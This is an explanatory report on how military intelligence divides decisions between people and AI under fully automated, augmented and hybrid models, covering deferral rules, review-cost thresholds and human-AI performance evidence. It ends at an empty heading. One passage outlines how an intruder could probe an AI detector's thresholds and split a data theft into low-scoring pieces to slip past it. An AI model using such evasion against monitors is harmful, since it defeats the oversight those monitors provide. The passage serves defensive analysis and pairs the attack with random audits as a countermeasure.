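# Fully automated, augmented and hybrid AI decision support in military intelligence

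## What are the three models, and what do they divide between people and machines?

Military intelligence is the gathering and interpreting of information so that commanders can make informed decisions. Much of that work now uses decision support systems, which are software that gathers, analyses or ranks information so that someone can decide. Such software dates from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how it grew from hand-written decision trees into programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data. These programs can recognise tanks and aircraft in sensor feeds, search phone calls and social media posts, and draft briefings. Armed forces differ in how much of each decision they leave to a person, and their approaches fall into three broad models.

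In the fully automated model, no person reviews a case before the system's output takes effect or passes to the next user. People set the rules beforehand and may audit the results afterwards. In the augmented model, AI searches, sorts or recommends, and a person decides every case. In the hybrid model, a set rule assigns some cases, or some stages of the work, to the system alone and the rest to a person.

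### One satellite image under each model

Suppose a satellite photographs a forest road, and a computer-vision model (software trained to recognise objects in pictures) marks a long shape under the trees as a mobile missile launcher, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The example is invented, but the technology it describes is already sold. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the US company Palantir that combines feeds from satellites, radars and acoustic sensors and uses computer vision to detect and track objects. Palantir says it also sends automatic notifications when the data meet conditions that users have set.

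Under full automation, staff decide weeks in advance that any launcher scoring above 0.8 goes onto the shared map of enemy positions. A launcher symbol appears on the map seconds after the image arrives, and a second satellite may receive an order to photograph the same road. Nobody looks at the image before this happens, though an auditor might review it the following month.

Under augmentation, the system uses the score only to move the image to the top of an analyst's queue, and it draws a box around the shape. The analyst pulls up last week's pictures of the road, sees the same shape beside a pile of cut timber, and records a logging truck. Nothing goes on the map until an analyst has decided what the image shows, whatever its score.

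A hybrid arrangement might use two thresholds. The software puts anything that scores above 0.95 straight onto the map, files away anything below 0.10, and sends the rest to an analyst. Sending a case to a person instead of settling it automatically is called deferral. The shape that scored 0.87 is therefore deferred, while a similar shape two kilometres up the road that scores 0.97 goes straight onto the map. Score thresholds are only one possible rule for dividing cases.

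All three models use the same software, picture and score, and differ only in what happens after the score. The labels therefore describe how work is arranged more than they describe the technology. A headquarters could switch models in an afternoon by changing a setting.

### Where the decision sits in the intelligence cycle

Intelligence staffs describe their work as a cycle, and *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) sets out its usual five phases. In planning and direction, a military decision maker states a need, normally as questions that need answers before a decision. Collection gathers material from human sources, imagery, signals and open sources. Processing makes that material usable by translating, decoding and standardising it, though there is often more than anyone can process in time. In analysis and production, analysts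 weigh information that may be incomplete and contradictory and build an assessment. Dissemination delivers the assessment as a report or a briefing. The resulting decision then raises new questions, which restart the cycle. Work also flows backwards between phases.

Analysts make decisions within the cycle, although on this picture the commander seems to decide outside it while everyone else prepares. For example, an analyst might study a long two-storey building with a fence and a parade ground and label it "barracks". The commander who reads the report will rarely reopen the question. Relying on the label, a planner adds the building to a list of military sites, a collection manager sends a drone to watch it, and a colleague estimates the size of the local brigade from its floor area. If the building is in fact a hostel for factory workers, the analyst made the mistake, but by the time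 anyone approves an operation, the label looks like background information.

People or machines also make smaller decisions earlier in the process, such as which road to photograph, whether a foreign word means "unit" or "battalion", and which intercepted messages to drop as irrelevant. *AI Enabled Decisions*, an article on the academic website E-International Relations, treats decisions as processes that are unlikely to stay wholly with people or wholly with machines. A promise that "a person always decides" therefore means little unless it specifies which decision.

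A common proposal is to automate the early phases of the intelligence cycle and keep people in the later ones. Frunzeti and Iftime, in *Integration of Artificial Intelligence*, assign repetitive tasks, data collection and initial processing to AI, and leave analysts to verify, interpret, supplement and contextualize the results. Nitzl and colleagues likewise hold that AI should assist analysts, not replace them, and that analysts must always be able to understand the information behind an assessment. This division is sensible, but its weakness is that the early phases determine what people see in the later ones.

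### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

A scheme from engineering psychology helps describe how work is divided between people and machines. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, who studied the remote control of undersea robots, ranked automation on ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) kept the levels but split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a low or high degree, independently of the others. The scheme was meant to give them an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. The paper argues that this choice matters because automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them.

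The stages apply to the satellite case like this, in one plausible system:

| Stage | The question at this stage | Who settles it | Model at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Which roads should the satellite photograph? | Scheduling software, from a list of priorities | Fully automated |
| Analysing it | Is this shape a launcher? | Software discards low scores; an analyst judges the rest | Hybrid |
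| Selecting a decision | Watch the object, report it or propose a strike? | Software ranks the options; an officer chooses | Augmented |
| Carrying it out | Who receives the report, and when? | Software sends it once the officer has signed | Fully automated |

Whether this system is automated has no single answer, so the model label has to apply to a named decision at a named stage. As a whole the system is hybrid, since the software settles some stages and people settle others. Yet a vendor could truthfully call it augmented, because an officer decides every case that reaches them. If the satellite returns 10,000 images, for example, the software might pass about 110 to the analyst, who sends 12 to the officer. The officer decides those 12 cases and has no part in the other 9,988.

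Ranking creates a less explicit version of the same problem. An augmented system that sorts 10,000 images and discards none leaves every image open to human review in principle. But if analysts review only the top 500, the ranking has in effect excluded the other 9,500, even though nobody set a rule to exclude them. This is worse than a hybrid system with an explicit threshold, which someone chose and can defend.

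*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) calls levels of shared work extremely influential but contentious, partly because a level doesn't describe how the person and the machine interact. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) instead adds more levels. It distinguishes 20 types of authority, because it allows either a human or an AI to hold the decision while the other contributes. It also endorses an earlier argument that the usual line between automation and augmentation is too stark, and it identifies a troubling position near the end of the scale, where an AI makes decisions that people should have been involved in but were not. Twenty types may help someone designing a single tool, but four stages and three models give most of the information needed to compare whole arrangements, and they are simple enough for a staff officer to remember.

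### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents more often describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can watch and intervene, and a person out of the loop has no part in the individual action. These terms roughly match the three models. Augmented systems keep a person in the loop, fully automated systems leave people on the loop or out of it, and a hybrid system keeps a person in the loop for the cases it defers and out of it for the rest.

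The match fails in several places, starting with "on". A supervisor may watch a map that fills with 400 machine-made symbols an hour and have the power to delete any of them, but each symbol the supervisor never examines still takes effect without review. By the definitions above, that is full automation, however alert the supervisor may be. The difference between "on" and "in" is what happens if the person does nothing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking directly whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction.

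"In the loop" can mislead too. An officer who approves a strike on a "barracks" is in the loop for the strike, but may not be for the identification if software labeled the building. *Who Holds the Reins?*, from Stanford's institute for international studies, argues that meaningful oversight is plausible when people have their own sources of information, but may be an illusion when they rely on the same inputs as the machine. An approver who sees only the detector's cropped picture and its score has little basis for disagreeing. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) raises the same worry about targeting, where people are assumed to make the final decisions but in some situations may not be involved enough or think critically enough. In *Losing the Loop*, written for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) expect the problem to grow as systems go from providing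 analysis to providing direction.

Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. They trace it to control engineering, where a robot's sensors feed a controller, the controller moves the robot, and an extended circuit lets a person monitor, operate or reprogram it. This is a real loop because instructions return to where the information came from. In everyday speech, a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" sends you news and does not expect you to act. An AI system can satisfy the everyday meaning by copying someone into its output, while its owner takes credit for the human control that the engineering meaning implies. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, after greenwashing.

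Their further claim, that decision systems have no return path, fits intelligence less well, because in the intelligence cycle a commander's decision leads to new questions and new collection. But this path is slow and works through future tasks. Nobody can use it to change a symbol already on the map, so the criticism largely stands. The loop terms are still worth knowing because they appear in rules and contracts, but they describe only whether a person is present at a given moment, not who decided the case.

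### Rival names for the same arrangements

Writers in this field use these terms in conflicting ways. Malatji (2025), in *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework*, sorts systems into manual, assisted, augmented and autonomous, and treats augmented intelligence as a "hybrid mode" that can run with the human in the loop or out of it. Alam (2022), in *Cybersecurity*, uses "hybrid augmented intelligence" for any arrangement in which a human expert takes part in the AI's analysis, which merges the augmented and hybrid models into one.

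Malatji's scheme differs from the one used here in substance as well as vocabulary, because it sorts systems by who is responsible rather than by who settles the individual case. Malatji classes the spam filter as assisted intelligence because the human operator keeps responsibility for the email. By the definitions here it is fully automated, because nobody reviews each message before it goes to the junk folder. The two criteria can lead to different classifications because a person or an institution can remain responsible under any of the three models.

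No paper clearly introduced automated, augmented and hybrid as a set of three, but the parts appear separately in different papers. *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a management article, comes close. It describes full delegation to AI, hybrid decision making in which human and AI decide in sequence, and an aggregated form that combines the decisions of both. The 2024 criteria-based scheme uses automation and augmentation in nearly the same senses as here, but its third category is collaboration. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025), a medical paper, divides the field into autonomy, assistance and augmentation, and uses "human in the loop" for assistance.

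The hybrid model has an older military precedent. *Decision Support Systems* (2010) proposed that software take over simple, pre-planned decisions from the commander and support the commander on complex ones. It set this boundary on the grounds that machines could not take over complex decisions. Software now drafts assessments and ranks courses of action, so a force has to choose where to set the boundary and justify that choice.

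*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 86 papers on data-analysis tools in which people and software share the work, and found no consensus on what "mixed-initiative" means. In what follows, "augmented" means that a person decides every case, and "hybrid" means that a set rule assigns some cases or stages to the system alone. Systems described as "assisted" or "collaborative" are given whichever of the three labels fits how they handle a case.

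### The vocabulary of error

A false alarm is a harmless object flagged as a threat, and a miss is a real threat that isn't flagged. The base rate is the share of all cases that really are what the system is looking for. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 satellite images show a launcher, a base rate of 0.1%. A detector that catches 9 of the 10 has one miss. If it also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless images, it produces about 100 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve is right. Most of the flags are wrong because launchers are rare, not because the detector has malfunctioned. Under full automation, all of those false alarms would go onto the map.

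Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A well-calibrated system is right in about 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence. A score of 0.87 can be treated as an 87% probability only after someone has checked such scores against known outcomes. The hybrid model depends especially on calibration when the score determines whether a person sees the case. Calibration also applies to people. Nitzl and colleagues report that NATO guidance has analysts rate an event's likelihood on a five-point scale from very likely to very unlikely, and separately rate their confidence in that judgement as high, medium or low, based on the quality of the information. An agency that kept these ratings could test the calibration of its analysts in the same way as that of its software.

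Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for the broader problem of overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They listed workload and the system's reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that there is still little behavioural research on the bias in military settings, and reports an experiment on target identification that compared West Point cadets with the general public. Automation bias can change which model a system fits, because an augmented system becomes fully automated in practice if the analyst accepts every recommendation without looking.

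## How does an AI output become a decision in each model?

In a hypothetical case, an army laptop sends 40 megabytes of data at 3 a.m. to a foreign server that no machine on its network has contacted before. An intruder may be copying files, or the laptop may be backing itself up through a new supplier. Detection software gives the event a score of 0.07, and the example assumes for simplicity that this score is well calibrated. The base can cut the laptop off from the network, which inconveniences its user but is easy to undo.

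### One alert, three routes

In every model, a sensor first records the connection, and software converts the record into measurements that the detector can use, such as the volume sent, the hour, and how far both depart from the laptop's usual pattern. The detector then computes the score. People have already shaped this score by choosing which traffic to record, which past events to train the detector on, and which of those events to label as intrusions.

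In a fully automated system, the software compares the score, 0.07, with a threshold of 0.02 that people set in advance. Because the score is higher, the software disconnects the laptop within a second and logs the event. No person acts until the user calls the help desk or an auditor opens the log. Users complain about false alarms, but a missed intruder may go unnoticed for months. Auditors therefore need to check a random sample of dismissed events as well, because looking only at complaints and disconnections would lead them to overestimate the share of intruders the detector catches.

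In an augmented system, the analyst decides whether to disconnect the laptop. The score moves the event up the analyst's queue, and the system adds a recommendation to disconnect and a list of the measurements that raised the score. The analyst calls the laptop's owner, learns that a contractor installed backup software that afternoon, and closes the case. The log should record the score, the recommendation and the decision, as well as what the analyst opened and how long the check took. Without those last two details, an auditor who finds that analysts accepted 99% of recommendations can't tell whether the detector is very good or the analysts have stopped checking.

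The hybrid system has two thresholds. The software dismisses events that score below 0.0055, disconnects the laptop for scores above 0.126, and sends everything in between to an analyst, including the event that scored 0.07. That event then waits in a queue, and the rule for what happens during the wait matters as much as the thresholds. If the laptop stays connected, the 40 megabytes may have grown to 4 gigabytes by the time an analyst looks. If the software disconnects the laptop first and the analyst confirms later, the analyst is only on the loop. Some queues close any case that nobody opens within an hour, so those decisions are fully automated. The log has to record which thresholds were in force and who approved them. An auditor can also add some automatically settled cases to the analysts' queue, unmarked, to see whether the analysts would have decided the same way.

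### How a hybrid system chooses what to defer

The oldest answer comes from machines that read print. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated reading smudged or badly printed characters as a problem of minimising expected risk. The designer sets weights beforehand for the consequences of each outcome, including an error, a correct reading and a rejection, in which the machine gives no answer.

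Under the resulting principle, Chow's rule, if the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the machine should reject a case whenever the probability of its best answer is 1 − c or less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) covers the case of two possible answers. With c at 0.2, the machine answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and otherwise rejects the case. Once c reaches 0.5, the machine has no reason to reject anything, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time.

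Lowering c makes the machine's confidence requirement stricter. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that a stricter requirement means more rejected cases, and that designers often plot the error rate against the reject rate to see the trade-off. When a headquarters chooses a point on that curve, it also chooses how many analysts to employ.

A score threshold catches only one of two kinds of uncertain case. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity, where a model can't reliably tell the classes apart, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. An ambiguous event tends to get a middling score and so reaches a person. A novel one may get any score, including a confident 0.001, so catching it takes a separate test of how far the case lies from the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues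 note that designers can place such a test in front of any existing detector as a filter, which suits armed forces that buy their detectors ready-made. But the filter usually can't find ambiguous cases, because it has no information about where the detector makes mistakes. A hybrid system for intelligence work therefore probably needs both the threshold and the filter.

Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to every rejection, as if the person who receives the rejected cases were equally good at all of them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a medical counterexample. A program is poor at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma and has low confidence in these cases, so it passes them all to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting this form, the patients would do better with the program's uncertain judgment.

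Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the program on the results of the whole system. Training minimises the total error, counting the program's error on cases it answers and the person's error on cases it defers. Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach is the special case of this method in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case. In one of their tests, the program predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. A second program with extra information stood in for the human decision-maker, and the researchers flipped its answers 30% of the time for younger defendants. This made the simulated person less accurate overall than the program, yet the best combination of the two beat either alone by deferring more of the older defendants' cases and fewer of the younger ones'. Two thresholds on the score could not have done this, because the score does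 not indicate where the reviewer is weak. Most simple hybrid arrangements that a headquarters might set up have the same limitation.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state that when all errors are equally serious, the ideal rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the program's best answer. They argue for training the program and the deferral rule together, rather than training the program first and comparing it with a separate estimate of the expert's reliability. A simple program trained alone is fitted to every kind of case and may fit none of them well, but one trained alongside an expert can be fitted mainly to the cases the expert gets wrong.

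One experiment with small photographs of animals and vehicles compared jointly and separately trained versions of a system that can defer to a person. The person was simulated from the answers of fifty online workers per image and was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system answered about half the images itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and deferred the rest, for 96.3% accuracy overall. The separately trained version answered nearly 80% of the images itself and scored 95.1% overall, so it reduced the person's workload but did not improve accuracy.

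A combination can also be worse than both its parts. In another test, on abusive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag compared the false-alarm rate for harmless tweets in African-American English with the rate for other harmless tweets. The rate for African-American English was higher by 0.226 with the program alone, 0.03 with a simulated expert, and 0.449 with the hybrid that compared the two confidences. Joint training did not reduce the gap significantly. An agency that finds its software and its analysts acceptable in separate tests therefore still doesn't know how the hybrid will perform.

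Joint training needs a record of analysts' past answers on cases where the truth later became known. Intelligence services often lack one, since many assessments never get a definite answer. Mozannar and Sontag eased the problem by collecting human answers for only a small part of their data and training a second program to predict where the person would err on the rest. Other methods add deferral to a finished model. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) derives one and shows that it is equivalent to applying Chow's 1957 rule to an adjusted set of probabilities, although estimating the probabilities has become much more elaborate since then.

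### Dividing by case, by stage or by situation

The rules so far divide work by case, sending some events to a person because of their features or scores. Dividing work by stage ignores these differences, so a garbled message gets the same treatment as a clear one. This is easier to explain and audit, but it assigns people to many easy cases and leaves them out of some hard ones.

A hybrid system can also change how work is divided between the software and analysts as conditions change, which human-factors researchers call adaptive automation. Suppose analysts at the base normally review the middle band of alerts. When an attack brings 5,000 alerts an hour, the software starts disconnecting every machine that scores above 0.02, and it returns to the normal rule once the queue falls below 50 alerts. The trigger could also be the time of day, the declared threat level or signs that an analyst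 is tiring.

Monadjemi and colleagues recount that in the 1980s Riley, an early theorist of shared control, rated automation separately on the machine's knowledge and its authority to act. Adaptive automation raises the authority without adding knowledge. At the base, the software gains the most authority during an attack, when the traffic looks least like its training data. That may still be better than leaving 4,000 alerts unopened, but the people who set the trigger should compare the two options beforehand, and the log should record every switch. Under Malatji's framework, which nobody has tested in a live setting, an organisation adjusts more slowly, moving from assisted to augmented to autonomous tools as its security practice matures.

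Recent deferral research has started to consider both the case and the situation in one rule. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) object that existing systems keep the same deferral threshold throughout a session, however tired the expert becomes. In their model, the expert warms up, peaks and then declines. Only deferred cases cause fatigue, so each deferral makes later answers slightly worse. Their program tracks the expert's workload and learns when to save the expert for harder cases, within upper and lower limits on deferrals. It beat earlier methods on several image collections at every level of human involvement tested. However, the experts were simulated and could not recover within a session, even with a break.

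*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that estimates an expert's current reliability without assuming a particular fatigue curve. Where available, it uses live feedback on whether the expert's recent answers were right or wrong. In image tests that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators, the system improved on a fixed rule by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. The gains were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' actual answers, although with 200 answers each, the smallest gain could have been due to chance. The benefit came mostly from the pattern of decline learned in training. Removing the live feedback reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, though feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

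For an intelligence unit, the result suggests that a simple adjustment for hours on shift may provide much of the gain. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert has recovered, because it receives too few new answers to judge by. Unless it defers some cases to check for recovery, it will keep deciding cases that a rested analyst would handle better. They also warn that shifting work away from a tired expert reduces human oversight if the program is wrong, and say that experts should be able to override it.

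### What each choice costs

All these methods compare the expected loss from letting the machine settle a case with the expected loss from asking a human reviewer. Let p be the probability that an event is a real threat, M the loss from a miss, F the loss from a false alarm, and r the loss from the time and delay of a review. Reviewers also make mistakes, so let m be the share of real threats they dismiss and f the share of harmless events they treat as threats.

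Dismissing the event costs something only if it was a threat, so the expected cost is pM. Acting on it costs something only if it was harmless, which gives (1 − p)F. Reviewing it always costs r. To that, add the chance that the event is a threat and the reviewer misses it, and the chance that it is harmless and the reviewer acts anyway:

r + pmM + (1 − p)fF

The rule is to choose the option with the lowest loss of the three. Mozannar and Sontag allow for a loss of the same form, which is the expert's error plus a penalty for consulting the expert.

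For the laptop, let one needless disconnection have a loss of 1, so F is 1. Assume that a missed intrusion is 50 times as bad and a review is a fifth as bad, so M is 50 and r is 0.2. If reviewers never err, reviewing has a loss of 0.2 whatever the event. Dismissing an event has an expected loss of 50p, which exceeds 0.2 when p is above 0.004. Acting on it has an expected loss of 1 − p, which exceeds 0.2 when p is below 0.8. People should therefore review every event with p between 0.004 and 0.8. The laptop's event, at 0.07, has an expected loss of 3.5 if dismissed, 0.93 if acted on and 0.2 if reviewed. Chow's rule is the special case where M and F both equal 1 and the review band runs from r to 1 − r. The band here is lopsided because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm.

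If reviewers dismiss 10% of real threats and act on 5% of harmless events, the expected loss from a review becomes 0.25 + 4.95p, and the band shrinks to between about 0.0055 and 0.126, the thresholds in the hybrid example. Nearly all of the change is in the upper threshold, and the reviewers' misses cause it. For an event with an even chance of being an intrusion, disconnecting the laptop at once has an expected loss of 0.5. Sending the event to a reviewer has an expected loss of about 2.7, because one intrusion in ten gets through, with a loss of 50. When acting does little harm and missing a threat does a lot, a fallible reviewer mostly adds chances to reject a sensible precaution.

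The review band depends on the action. If the response to an intrusion is to wipe a server that holds the only copy of a field hospital's records, a needless wipe can't be undone. Setting F at 1,000 to reflect this, with everything else unchanged, moves the review band to between about 0.53 and 0.995.

| Reviewer and action | Dismiss below | Review between | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs; disconnect a laptop (F = 1) | 0.004 | 0.004 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
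| m = 0.1, f = 0.05; disconnect a laptop (F = 1) | 0.0055 | 0.0055 and 0.126 | 0.126 |
| m = 0.1, f = 0.05; wipe a server (F = 1,000) | 0.53 | 0.53 and 0.995 | 0.995 |

The top of the band rises because the software should almost never wipe a server on its own. The bottom rises too, so even an event with a 30% chance of being an intrusion should not go to a reviewer. With the reviewer's 5% false-alarm rate, five of every 100 harmless events sent for review would end in a wiped server. That is an average loss of 50 per harmless event, as much as the loss from a missed intrusion. "Dismiss" here means only "do not wipe", and the base can still disconnect the server or watch it. Each action therefore needs its own thresholds, and a headquarters that uses one threshold for every response to a detector's alerts has almost certainly got some of those responses wrong.

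If a second reviewer must also agree before anyone wipes the server, and the two reviewers' errors are independent, f falls from 0.05 to 0.0025 while m rises from 0.1 to 0.19. The band widens to between about 0.07 and 0.99, even with the cost of review doubled. This widening depends on the errors being independent. Two officers who look at the same screen and the same score will tend to make the same mistake, in which case the second review adds cost but little benefit.

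Review is worth having only if r is less than (1 − m − f) × MF / (M + F). For the laptop and the fallible reviewer, this limit is about 0.83, so full automation would have a lower expected cost if a review cost nearly as much as a needless disconnection. The rule never favours reviewing every case, because every review has a cost and dismissing an event with a probability near zero costs almost nothing. An augmented system therefore needs another justification, such as a legal duty or doubt about whether p means anything.

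### Where the rule breaks down

That doubt is often justified. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that good probability estimates can be hard to get from deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most modern detectors. If events that score 0.004 are threats 4% of the time, the hybrid system dismisses them at an average loss of 2, compared with about 0.45 for reviewing them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

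The decision depends only on which side of each threshold the probability falls. As Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe, if the system acts on anything above 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. They train classifiers to determine only whether a case lies above or below each threshold, without estimating the probability itself. Checking a threshold as low as 0.0055 still takes a long time. Among 1,000 events with exactly that probability of being an intrusion, five or six intrusions are expected, but anything from two to ten would be unsurprising. A unit needs many thousands of resolved cases before it can say that its lower threshold is in the right place, and it may never have that many for rare threats.

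The values of M and F raise a different problem, because no measurement can settle them. If the security officer argues that a missed intrusion is 500 times as bad as a needless disconnection, rather than 50 times, the review band with the fallible reviewer drops to between about 0.0006 and 0.015. The laptop's event at 0.07 now leads to disconnection without review, so the officer has removed the analyst from the decision by taking the threat more seriously. For actions that may kill people, M and F are moral and political judgements, and two reasonable commanders could differ by a factor of a hundred. One workable response is to run the rule with every pair of values that someone is prepared to defend, and to automate only where all of them give the same answer. If opinions range from 50 to 500, everyone agrees on dismissing below 0.0006 and disconnecting above 0.126.

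Even with agreed costs, a rule that treats each case separately can send 900 events a day to a team that can handle 300. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves the form of the best policy when each person or program can take only a fixed share of the work. This policy subtracts a "shadow price" from the expected performance of whoever is in short supply, then gives each case to whoever has the highest resulting score. With one person and one program, the person gets the cases where their advantage over the program is largest. These are not necessarily the cases where the program is least certain, because the person may find those just as hard.

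The cost rule adds the shadow price to r. Raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 narrows the laptop band from 0.0055–0.126 to about 0.012–0.076. The software then settles more cases at both ends, dismissing some threats without review and disconnecting some harmless machines. This is better than letting the queue overflow, which leaves whichever cases are at the back unread. Wu and colleagues also show how to adjust the price as work arrives, by raising the penalty on anyone who has recently had more than their share. Their limits hold on average over the long run, so a team with enough analysts for an average month can still be overwhelmed in one night. The rule also needs adjusting for tired reviewers. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose false-alarm rate on mammograms rose from about 17% to 28% over a morning. If an analyst's false-alarm rate rose in the same way and the other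 figures stayed the same, the band would narrow from 0.008–0.108 to 0.011–0.090.

The rule is most vulnerable to an opponent who knows about it. The calculation treats p as a property of the event, but an intruder can choose events to suit the detector. The intruder can send small test transfers, note which ones lead to a disconnection, and work out roughly where the thresholds are. The intruder can then send the 40 megabytes in 400 pieces of 100 kilobytes, each scoring below 0.0055. Calibration on last year's traffic does not prevent this, because last year's small transfers were harmless. The intruder can also flood the middle band with decoys until the reviewers fall behind. If the base responds by raising the penalty the rule assigns to review, or by handing authority to the software, a narrower band of events goes to the reviewers. Hendrickx and colleagues count deliberately misleading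 inputs among the reasons why cases differ from the training data, so a novelty filter may catch some of them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites several papers on defending learned deferral against attacks.

A defence that takes fewer resources is to review some dismissed events at random. If analysts open 1% of them, there is about a 98% chance that a person sees at least one of the 400 pieces, and the intruder cannot find out which one by probing. A single 100-kilobyte transfer looks ordinary on its own, so the random check helps only if the analyst's screen also shows the other 399.

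## Does a person checking the AI make the decision better?

The cost rule treated a reviewer's error rates as fixed. But in an augmented system, the reviewer usually sees the machine's answer, which can change those rates. An analyst may dismiss an intrusion they would have caught unaided because the detector scored it at 0.01, or catch one that looked ordinary until the detector flagged it. The augmented model assumes that the help outweighs the harm, so that a person checking the AI makes better decisions than the AI alone.

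### Two partners or the better one

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered experiments that could test this assumption. They screened 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that met their criteria, which included reporting the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, supplied 106 experiments and 370 measurements of the effect of combining people with AI. Participants included doctors, students and online workers.

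People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than the better of the two partners working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average human-AI pair would rank at about the 74th percentile of unaided people, but only at about the 41st percentile of results from the better partner. A vendor can truthfully quote the first comparison, but it could mislead a headquarters that is choosing between the pair and the software alone.

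The averages cover very different results, depending largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that tested several tasks with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the pair 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the pair 90%. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement, while people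 who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

The result also depended on the kind of task. The pair did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone when participants chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 better when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, although the gain on open-ended tasks rests on only 34 measurements and could be zero. Labelling a shape as a launcher or an alert as an intrusion is a choice from fixed options, so these core augmented tasks fall in the group with losses, while drafting an assessment counts as open-ended.

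These experiments mostly used tasks built for the laboratory, and none included a model released after mid-2023. Better models probably make it more common for a person and an AI together to do worse than the AI alone, because the AI is now the stronger partner on more tasks. Wilson and colleagues conclude from the meta-analysis that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. That goes a little too far, because a person working with a better AI can still do better than the same person working with a worse one. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained the most from AI that outperformed them.

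### What a checker has to get right

Simple arithmetic shows why a strong AI is hard to improve by checking. Let a be the AI's accuracy, s the share of its errors that the checker corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the checker replaces with wrong ones. The accuracy of the pair is

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)s

which is higher than a only if s(1 − a) is greater than wa. In the bird experiment, people lifted accuracy from 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred images. On the hotel reviews they spoiled four more answers per hundred than they corrected.

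Suppose a checker corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils a tenth of its right answers:

| AI alone | AI with this checker | Largest share of right answers the checker could spoil without lowering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 79.2% | 18.5% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 5.6% |
| 97% | 88.8% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 89.6% | 0.5% |

The checker makes decisions better with the weakest system and worse with the other three. In practice s and w would change with the AI, since people overrule a reliable system less often, but they would then catch a smaller share of its errors as well as spoil a smaller share of its right answers.

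Accuracy also weights every error equally. With the 97% system and 1,000 events, this checker corrects 15 errors and creates 97 new ones. If the 15 were intrusions the detector had missed, and the 97 were harmless laptops the analyst disconnected, the check is still worth having. At the earlier ratio of 50 to 1, it avoids a loss of 750 and causes a loss of 97. If the analyst's new errors were dismissed intrusions, the check would do far more harm than good. Vaccaro and colleagues limit their own conclusion to the aspects of performance measured in the experiments they reviewed. A force therefore can't judge its own system by the average of those 106 experiments, and has to count which errors its checkers remove and which they add.

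One alternative is to give each partner only the parts of a task that it does better, which is close to the hybrid model. The evidence for this is limited, because only three of the experiments divided sub-tasks between person and machine in advance. Their average gain was 0.22 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87), so the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

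### What the Air Force's planning trials compared

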